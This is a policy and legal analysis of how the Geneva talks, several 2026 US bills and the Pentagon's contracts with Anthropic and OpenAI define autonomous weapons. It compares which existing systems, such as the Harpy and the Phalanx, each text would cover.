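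A ban on weapons that target people has good precedents. States have banned anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, and long ago gave up using exploding bullets against people. But the same policy note warns against using such a ban to exempt all other weapons from regulation. It cites a 2019 German army paper that proposed banning only lethal anti-personnel systems, which left out weapons intended mainly for use against objects, weapons with several purposes, and weapons that use less lethal force against people. Exempting weapons with several purposes is a problem because an army could give almost any weapon a second purpose.

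#### Objects that are military by nature

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, because a requisitioned bus may be civilian again by the time a weapon hits it, while a tank very rarely becomes a civilian object. The chair's earlier drafts included this restriction, but the July 2026 version did not. Supporters can raise both proposals again during the two further years of talks.

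A drafter could turn the ICRC's limits on targets into a rule that requires a person's approval for every attack except those on objects that are military by nature. The ICRC does not offer the limits as exemptions from human approval, and it would still want supervision and limits on time and area for a weapon that attacks tanks. Such a rule would be fairly easy to apply, because an official could read the list of target profiles in the weapon's software and strike out "fuel pump" and "lorry". No list in the software shows whether a weapon is offensive.

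The drawback is that people are often inside objects that are military by nature. A tank has a crew of three or four, and a destroyer about three hundred. The ICRC's argument is about mistakes, and a machine that sinks an enemy destroyer has not made a mistake. That argument could not justify the exemption to someone who believes, as Vance does, that people must make life-and-death decisions. Of the substitutes in the table, only the one for incoming munitions addresses both concerns, and it would leave the Harpy and every other munition that hunts for crewed equipment under the rule.

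### The dispute over "lethal" in Geneva

The word "lethal" entered the Geneva talks through the title of the expert group. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep the word because it was part of the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and many others thought it unnecessary. They argued that the law of war does not distinguish weapons by lethality, that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and not a feature of it, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects.

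The legal argument is sound. As Panama reminded the group, the law protects civilians from injury and their property from destruction. States have also banned blinding lasers, which do not kill. The argument from the mandate is weaker, because a group's title need not limit what it writes. But the group worked by consensus, so no text could have passed without the states that relied on this argument. Varella suspected some of them of wanting to prolong the debate or narrow any treaty. That may be true of some, but in 2026 South Korea and Australia offered wording that would have excluded very little.

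The chair kept the word "lethal" but removed most of its limiting effect. His September 2025 draft defined it as having the capacity to kill a person, and added that a system stays in the class even when someone uses it in a way that does not kill. He later dropped the definition but kept the addition. The December version by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts gave examples of nonlethal use, "to damage or destroy objects or to cause injury". Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clarification but still wanted "lethal" removed.

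On 31 August 2026 the dispute over the main sentence reopened. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea suggested specifying that the weapon engages a target "with lethal force" or in a way "causing death to a person". Australia explained that the phrase would only make clear that the weapon must be able to use such force. The chair added "with lethal force" to his text that afternoon and told the room he needed it for consensus.

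Panama asked what "lethal force" meant, and whether an autonomous weapon would fall outside the class if a civilian it attacked lost a limb but survived. Austria, Cuba and Nigeria also objected, partly because the phrase seemed to contradict the subparagraph on non-lethal use. The chair answered that in criminal law, lethal force is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. Russia pointed out that international law does not define the term and preferred a reference to lethal consequences.

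The adopted paragraph 25 is closer to the Russian idea. It refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which appears to be the kind of wording the chair had resisted, because nobody knows the result until after the weapon has fired. His statement of 4 September removes most of this difficulty by applying the capability test to the manner of engagement too. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that delegations must read the main sentence together with the subparagraph. A weapon belongs to the class if it can kill in this way, whether or not a given attack kills anyone.

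On that reading, "lethal" excludes little. Almost any weapon with a warhead or bullets can kill someone, so the word excludes only equipment such as jammers, and perhaps a small interceptor drone that destroys other drones by ramming them. The change from "lethal force" to "loss of life" did narrow the class on the point Panama raised. The chair's borrowed definition included force likely to cause serious injury, whereas the adopted wording excludes systems that can maim but not kill.

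### Anti-materiel weapons with people on board

Delegates in Geneva used "lethal" to describe weapons, but the common wording about offensive systems uses it to describe force. A particular use of a lethal weapon may not be lethal. A Harpy that dives on an unattended radar will probably kill nobody, while one that dives on a radar with its crew beside it very probably will kill someone. The munition cannot detect whether the crew is there, and the people who launched it cannot tell either.

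If "lethal force" means force directed at people, a weapon that attacks tanks never initiates it, even when it kills their crews. The ICRC has rejected that reading, and Article 36's policy note quotes its observation that anti-materiel weapons can kill people in or near the buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft they target. If the phrase means force likely to kill someone, a weapon that attacks tanks is covered, but one that attacks incoming missiles mostly is not. This reading fits Vance's reason for the rule. A drafter could secure it by writing "force capable of killing a person, including a person inside or near the target". The rule would then apply to the Harpy as a type, without anyone having to guess whether a crew was present.

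The common wording creates another problem because "lethal" qualifies only the force a system initiates, so a system that "selects targets" is covered whatever it then does to them. Soldiers talk of selecting targets for jamming or surveillance, and Ireland's delegate noted on 31 August that some targeting, such as the use of surveillance assets, involves no force. Read literally, the rule would require a person to approve each radio signal that an offensive jamming aircraft selected to block. "Select targets for attack" would avoid this, provided "attack" has its legal meaning of an act of violence.

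### Less-lethal weapons and the police

A system that fires rubber bullets, tear gas or electric darts at people would probably fall outside every definition discussed so far. Its owner will call it protective rather than offensive, and less lethal. In 2022 the American company Axon announced a remotely operated drone armed with a Taser, intended to stop school shootings, and paused the project after most members of its ethics board resigned. An operator would have fired that weapon, but software that follows a person and does the aiming on the operator's behalf is already common in ordinary drones.

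The Geneva text also misses such systems because the CCW applies only to armed conflict, not to riots or ordinary policing. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Department of Defense. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School notes that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control, and that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

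The case for including police systems comes from human rights law, which is stricter than the law of war about when force may be used. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that under human rights law, force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force is a last resort to protect life. Soldiers may shoot enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, but police may not shoot suspects who pose none, so matching a stored profile of a person holding a gun does much less to justify force by a police weapon than by a military one. The report adds that people may behave differently in front of a machine, and that it may mistake their fear for a threat. It also questions whether a machine could distinguish peaceful protesters from violent ones, and warns that the threat of its use could keep people from protesting.

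Most of these objections apply whether the machine fires live or rubber bullets, and rubber bullets sometimes kill. The organisation therefore wants a treaty that covers all autonomous weapons, in war and in peace, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous. A human-in-the-loop rule could achieve most of this by replacing "lethal force" with "force against a person, or force capable of killing a person". The first phrase would cover the Taser drone, and the second would cover the anti-tank munition.

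Police forces may reply that a person's approval matters less when the result is a bruise, but the Pentagon exempts its own non-lethal autonomous weapons from senior review only if they use non-kinetic force against materiel targets. An autonomous system that fired rubber bullets at people would need the same review as one that fired live rounds.

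## How US bills and supplier contracts word the class

Five US senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and three members of the House followed in July. Just Security counts the Senate bills among the first serious attempts in Congress to set safeguards for military AI. None of the bills had become law by early December. Most start from the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, then change a verb, add an exception or extend their requirements beyond weapons. These small changes affect which existing weapons the class includes.

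### S.4682: "select and engage"

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S.4682) on 4 June. The bill copies the 2012 directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage" targets. That definition covers the Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode, but excludes any weapon for which a person selects or engages the target.

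The bill's main duty covers more than its definition does. It applies to "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the Department of Defense develops, acquires or operates, and the bill does not define an AI capability. American software similar to Habsora would presumably count as one, so the duty would apply to it without anyone having to show that it selects targets.

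The bill's duty is much weaker than a human-in-the-loop requirement. The department must design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which the bill defines as the ability to understand the system's operational context, to supervise and stop the use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. An operator can have these abilities without deciding on any attack, so a person on the loop would be enough.

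Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, stop it, and take manual control when an enemy jams it, but each of these duties applies only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". The Harpy has no radio link, so a government lawyer could argue that supervising it in flight is not appropriate given its design. A maker could then avoid the duty by leaving out the equipment needed to meet it.

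The bill is stricter about testing. Before troops receive a weapon capable of selecting and engaging targets "without human supervision", the Pentagon's director of operational testing must certify that it meets the bill's requirements. The tests must include attempts to jam and deceive the weapon, and testers must repeat them after any significant software update or change in operating environment. If an update gave a sentry gun an automatic mode, the old certificate would no longer be enough, provided officials judged the update significant. It is less clear whether the Phalanx needs a certificate, because a sailor normally watches it in automatic mode but it could fire with nobody watching.

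S.4682 provides that nothing in it prohibits weapons designed to intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision remains part of their design. It doesn't use the word "offensive". The navy may therefore keep using the Phalanx, which stays in the class and is subject to the duties on records and training. This is better than a blanket exemption for defensive systems, which would remove those duties. The bill also defines the use of force as kinetic force, "lethal or non-lethal", so it would cover a military robot that fired rubber bullets but not a jammer.

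One clause uses "or" and would require the department to record incidents in which a system "selected or engaged" targets against a commander's intent, whether or not an attack followed. If an officer rejected a school that the software had recommended as a target, the recommendation would probably count as an incident, and investigators could learn from the mistake even though nobody was killed.

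### S.4697: "identify, select, or engage"

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S.4697 on 8 June. According to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*, the bill would give a human commander the final say on any course of action taken by an autonomous weapon. The bill's text is looser than Gizmodo's description about what the commander must decide. Its coverage of weapons is wider than S.4682's in some respects and narrower in others.

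The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on its own once activated, so a weapon that can do any one of the three qualifies. An AMRAAM missile engages an aircraft on its own after the pilot fires it, so on a literal reading it is autonomous. It also fits the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only targets that an operator has already selected.

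Classifying a weapon as both autonomous and semi-autonomous often makes no difference, because the main duties apply to both classes. It does matter for the senior review before development and fielding, because the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review only if they lack the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". Under a literal reading, every homing missile has that capability, so the exemption covers almost no weapons. Schiff almost certainly did not intend this, and replacing "or" with "and" would fix it.

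The definition also requires the weapon to act without "further intervention by or communication with" a human operator. This wording narrows the class because the weapon must act without either. A drone might stream video to an operator and abort if the link fails, while its software chooses and attacks targets without human approval. That drone seems to fall outside the definition because it cannot attack without communication. A further clause on supervised weapons doesn't cover it either, since that clause also requires a weapon to act without communication. The reference to communication adds little otherwise, because "without further intervention" already covers a weapon that stops communicating after launch.

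Most of the bill's duties apply only to weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Its definition of AI comes from a 2020 law and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The Harpy compares radar signals with a stored library, which might meet that definition, but the Pentagon could argue that signal matching from the 1990s is not AI. Most of the duties could then not apply to a crude weapon that attacks on its own.

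The bill requires a "designated commander" to be accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" and to exercise ultimate discretion, judgment and control over the use of force. It defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That officer may be far removed from the weapon's use. The commander can authorise a whole class of attacks at once, without approving each strike. The weapon must stay within a set time, area and group of targets, and stop if it cannot. The commander must review the case again before the weapon attacks targets outside the original authorisation.

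The provision closest to a human-in-the-loop rule concerns lost communications, and it applies whether or not the weapon uses AI. An armed uncrewed platform that loses its link must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A Switchblade that stays locked on its operator's chosen target complies. But the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antenna for contacting an operator, so its maker could say that it had no communications to lose. The provision also lets operators select "general classes or specific types of targets" beforehand. An operator who selected "enemy radars" before launching a Harpy might therefore satisfy it, even though the bill's definition of a specific target group excludes general classes and types. Deleting the reference to general classes and specific types from the provision would close this second gap.

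S.4697 exempts defensive weapons more carefully than the word "offensive" would. It exempts systems used exclusively against incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles if there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. A Phalanx that sailors also use against small boats might lose the exemption because it is not "exclusively" a missile defence. The next item in the list of exemptions is "unmanned aircraft systems", with no mention of defence against them, so the text appears to exempt drones when the drafters presumably meant to exempt defences against drones.

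The bill exempts mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire. It also exempts software that only identifies potential targets, which the verb "identify" might otherwise cover. If the bill became law, the department would have to review the covered weapons already in service and immediately stop using any it could not declare compliant.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026. The bill keeps "select and engage" for weapons and expressly classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous when crews follow suitable procedures. It creates a separate category of "high-consequence" AI applications, which includes software that recommends targets for lethal operations. An official of at least under secretary rank would have to approve such software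 in writing, and Congress would normally have to be notified 15 days before its first use. This seems cleaner than stretching the definition of a weapon to cover software, but approval before first use would not ensure that an officer properly examined each target the software proposed.

### Kelly's provision in the defence authorization bill

The bills had a better chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its version for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of one that Kelly prepared with Representative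 Suhas Subramanyam.

The committee's text would require that systems let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The first phrase comes from Kelly's bill and the second from Directive 3000.09. As in S.4682, operators must be able to supervise and stop the systems, and the department must keep records of how the systems select targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the measure essentially bans the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

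Published accounts of Kelly's provision quote these duties but not its definition of the weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the provision codifies the directive. The directive and S.4682 both define autonomous weapons by "select and engage", so the provision very probably does too.

Putting the senior review into law would stop the department from abolishing it by memorandum. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer go further, saying the provision would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the attack process. That is only partly right, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association points out, and the committee's added requirements for supervision and intervention would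 not make a person approve each attack.

The committee was much firmer about nuclear weapons. Its text bars AI and autonomous technology from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no reference to appropriate levels. It did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so the rule would still let AI help select targets.

The text assigns much of the checking of these weapons to the director of operational testing, but the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. Such a cut could cause a rule that depends on testing to fail in practice, even if its wording stays the same.

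The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, even though it included his provision, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran. The committee reported it on 15 June as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which contains a section headed "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 in favour of beginning debate, but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes. Democrats objected to the military action against Iran and to the level of spending.

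The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Arms Control Association calls the House version sparer. It would require updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports, and would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. That programme resembles Kelly's record of incidents, but the bill would leave the Pentagon to write the definition when it updates the policy.

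On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the final bill's prospects uncertain, with spending and Iran the main disputes. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. No final text had appeared by early December. If Congress doesn't finish the bill before the new Congress convenes in January, the provision lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which probably improves the provision's chances.

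### The House bill of July 2026

On 17 July, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. Beyer said no machine should have "the power to decide to kill a human being on its own". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that the bill would ensure humans make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force.

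The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use a covered system for an "intentionally lethal purpose". Any one of the three would satisfy this requirement, and oversight is the easiest to provide. A person who watches a weapon and can stop it exercises oversight without making the final decision. The requirement also applies to the decision to use the system, which for a loitering munition could mean the launch. The sponsors' announcement, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions "meaningful human oversight", but that clause of the bill does not include the word "meaningful".

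"Intentionally lethal" is narrower than "lethal". An officer who sends a Harpy to destroy a radar could say the purpose was to destroy equipment, even if the officer expected the radar's crew to die. The phrase is a reasonable way to exclude accidents, but a drafter could also exclude them by covering only deaths that the user could reasonably foresee.

The bill defines autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" targets, and expressly includes those that operators supervise. It also covers any use of force "involving" an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", a term it does not define, so an airstrike that an officer planned with Maven would count.

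For the first five years, a commander or operator must also verify any target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Axios describes this as a check against a non-AI source, but "not exclusively" would also allow a report that software drafted and an analyst lightly edited. It is also unclear whether the condition applies to "secondary source" or only to "data". If it applies only to "data", an officer could check one AI system's target against another's output.

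Read literally, this temporary clause is still stricter than the permanent one because it requires a person to verify *any* target. A crew that launched a Harpy before the enemy radar had started transmitting could not comply unless "target" could mean a type of object. The Pentagon would probably choose that looser reading, since it treats such weapons as acceptable with the right review.

The check might not have saved the school in Minab. The original error was in a database that people maintained, so an officer who checked the target against it would have found a non-AI source confirming the mistake. A better clause would require recent evidence about the target, from any source.

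The bill exempts American missile defence systems, and any other defence system designed to engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" in use against the United States or its forces. "Other weapons" could include an enemy's crewed aircraft or a rocket launcher that is firing, so a munition designed to hunt such launchers might qualify as defence. The exemption for missile defence has no condition about people, so it would cover a Patriot battery that fired at a friendly jet, as happened in 2003.

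Axios considered the defence authorization bill the most likely way for any such limits to pass. The House passed its version five days after Beyer introduced his bill, which left little time to add his proposal to it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Congress took up the subject partly because of a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prohibited the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios writes that this caused tension over the company's limits. By February the Pentagon was insisting on a contract that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused.

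Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and could not exercise the judgment of trained troops. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and he supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

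The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that the law already governed its conduct. It would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. It also considered speed essential. According to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January AI strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages other defence contractors from using the company's products.

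The department's argument about authority is a serious one, because voters can remove a government whose weapons policy they dislike but cannot remove a company's managers. If a supplier decided in the middle of a war that some use was "fully autonomous", commanders could lose a tool they depended on. And if the Pentagon accepted one company's limits, others could ask for their own. But a manufacturer may ordinarily refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and it often knows the product's faults better than the buyer does. The dispute was therefore more about who should have the power to rule out such weapons than about whether the Pentagon planned to build them.

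Anthropic's reason for its prohibition, that its models are not reliable enough, may also stop applying as the models improve. A company that relied on this reason alone would have to reconsider once tests showed that its models made fewer errors than soldiers. Vance's reason for a human in the loop, that decisions over life and death belong to people, would apply whatever the tests showed.

Anthropic excluded only a narrow class of weapons. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. That description presumably leaves out a Phalanx in automatic mode while a sailor supervises it, as well as software that recommends targets to an officer. The prohibition would cover a munition like the Harpy if it relied on Claude. Anthropic could therefore keep its prohibition while American forces used Claude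 on the first day of the war with Iran, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report. They also note speculation that Claude had a part in the strike on the Minab school, and cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker's view that Maven and the officials behind it bore much more responsibility.

### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon just after the talks with Anthropic broke down. Under the clause Varella quotes, OpenAI's system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

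OpenAI's clause applies only where law or policy requires human control of a weapon, and very little American law or policy does. Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate levels of human judgment, which need not include control of each attack. If policy permits a weapon to attack without human control, the clause does not prohibit OpenAI's system from directing it. For most weapons, the clause adds little to a duty to follow existing Pentagon rules.

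The verb "direct" is also open to dispute, because a model that chose a target for a drone steered by another program might not "independently direct" the drone. The wording "select targets for attack or initiate an attack" would be harder to avoid.

OpenAI defended the agreement partly on technical grounds, saying that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and that its own staff would remain involved. The cloud-only limit does prevent some uses, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a model in a data centre. Engineers can also check this limit more easily than a promise about human control. It would not prevent a cloud model from selecting targets for drones that stayed connected.

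### When a supplier draws the class

A law about autonomous weapons can cover every weapon a military uses, whoever makes it, while a supplier's term covers only what the military does with that supplier's product. Anthropic's prohibition had no effect on the Harpy or the Phalanx, neither of which needs Claude, and the Pentagon could turn to another company's model. The president's memorandum of June 2026 made switching easier by ordering procurement rules for the rapid adoption of models "from multiple vendors". One supplier's refusal may therefore only change which model the military uses, without keeping a person in every decision to kill.

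The bills and contracts would also be enforced differently. Under S.4682 the department would send Congress regular reports and could not field certain weapons without a certificate. A supplier usually learns little about classified operations, and if it suspects a breach it can complain, sue or withdraw its product. Withdrawing the product could endanger soldiers, and the department has a strong reason to replace a supplier that threatens to do so, as Anthropic found. Outside researchers can compare the full text of the bills, but the public normally sees only the parts of a military contract that one of the parties chooses to publish.

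Contracts have the practical advantage of speed. A supplier can write a limit within days and revise it when its model changes, while the authorization bill had still not passed nearly six months after the committee approved it.

The effect of OpenAI's clause also depends on which version of the law or policy applies. If "department policy" means the policy in force at the time of use, the Pentagon can widen or narrow OpenAI's promise by rewriting Directive 3000.09, without the company's consent. OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so that later changes would not weaken it. That protects the company against a looser directive, but it also ties the contract to the flexible standard of the 2023 text. If Congress later passed a stricter law, the Pentagon would have to obey it whatever the contract said.

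Congress has the same problem with its own laws, because two of its reporting requirements use the Pentagon's categories. Basumallik and colleagues describe a provision of last year's defence act that requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of the directive within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration. The defence act for fiscal 2025, a year earlier, requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons under the directive. If the Pentagon moved missiles that search for ships, for example, into a category that needs no senior review, it would have fewer approvals and waivers to report, even though Congress had not changed the law.

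S.4682 and Beyer's bill avoid most of this by writing the definition of an autonomous weapon into the statute. Beyer's bill also applies its requirements in addition to the directive "or any successor regulation", so a new directive could not replace them. Some flexibility makes sense for technical matters such as testing methods, which change with the technology. Leaving the definition of the class flexible would be a mistake, because the agency the rule is meant to restrain could then change what the rule covers.

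### Seven weapons under five texts

The table shows whether each text, after its exceptions, covers a weapon as an autonomous weapon. It treats every weapon as if American forces owned it. A question mark means the text is unclear. The last column assumes that Kelly's provision follows the directive and S.4682 wherever those two agree.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | GGE paragraph 25 | S.4682 | S.4697 | Kelly provision |
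|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMRAAM locked on before launch | No | No | No | ? | No |
| Switchblade 600 that keeps its lock | No | No | No | ? | No |
| Drone at the petrol station | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| Habsora with an approving officer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anti-vehicle mine | No | ? | ? | No | ? |

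S.4697 does not clearly cover or exempt the Phalanx, because the bill's exception applies only if the gun fires exclusively at incoming munitions and nobody's death is reasonably foreseeable. The directive exempts the gun only from the senior review.

The other four texts do not cover the AMRAAM and the Switchblade because a person chose the target aircraft or vehicle. They fit S.4697's definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because the word "or" means a weapon can qualify by engaging a target, even if a person selected it.

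Four texts leave unclear whether the people who chose the petrol station had already selected the drone's target. S.4697 is clearer because it excludes "a specific type of target" from the groups that an operator can select, and the drone's software had reportedly learned to recognise types of object.

The directive and S.4697 exclude mines by name. S.4682 does not mention them, so whether it covers them depends on whether a pressure fuse "selects" a lorry. The words "identifying" and "selecting" in paragraph 25 raise the same doubt, although the Geneva experts thought a separate protocol dealt with mines adequately. Kelly's provision could follow either of its American models.

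Habsora is not an autonomous weapon under any of the five texts, but S.4682 would still apply its main duty to such software as an AI capability.
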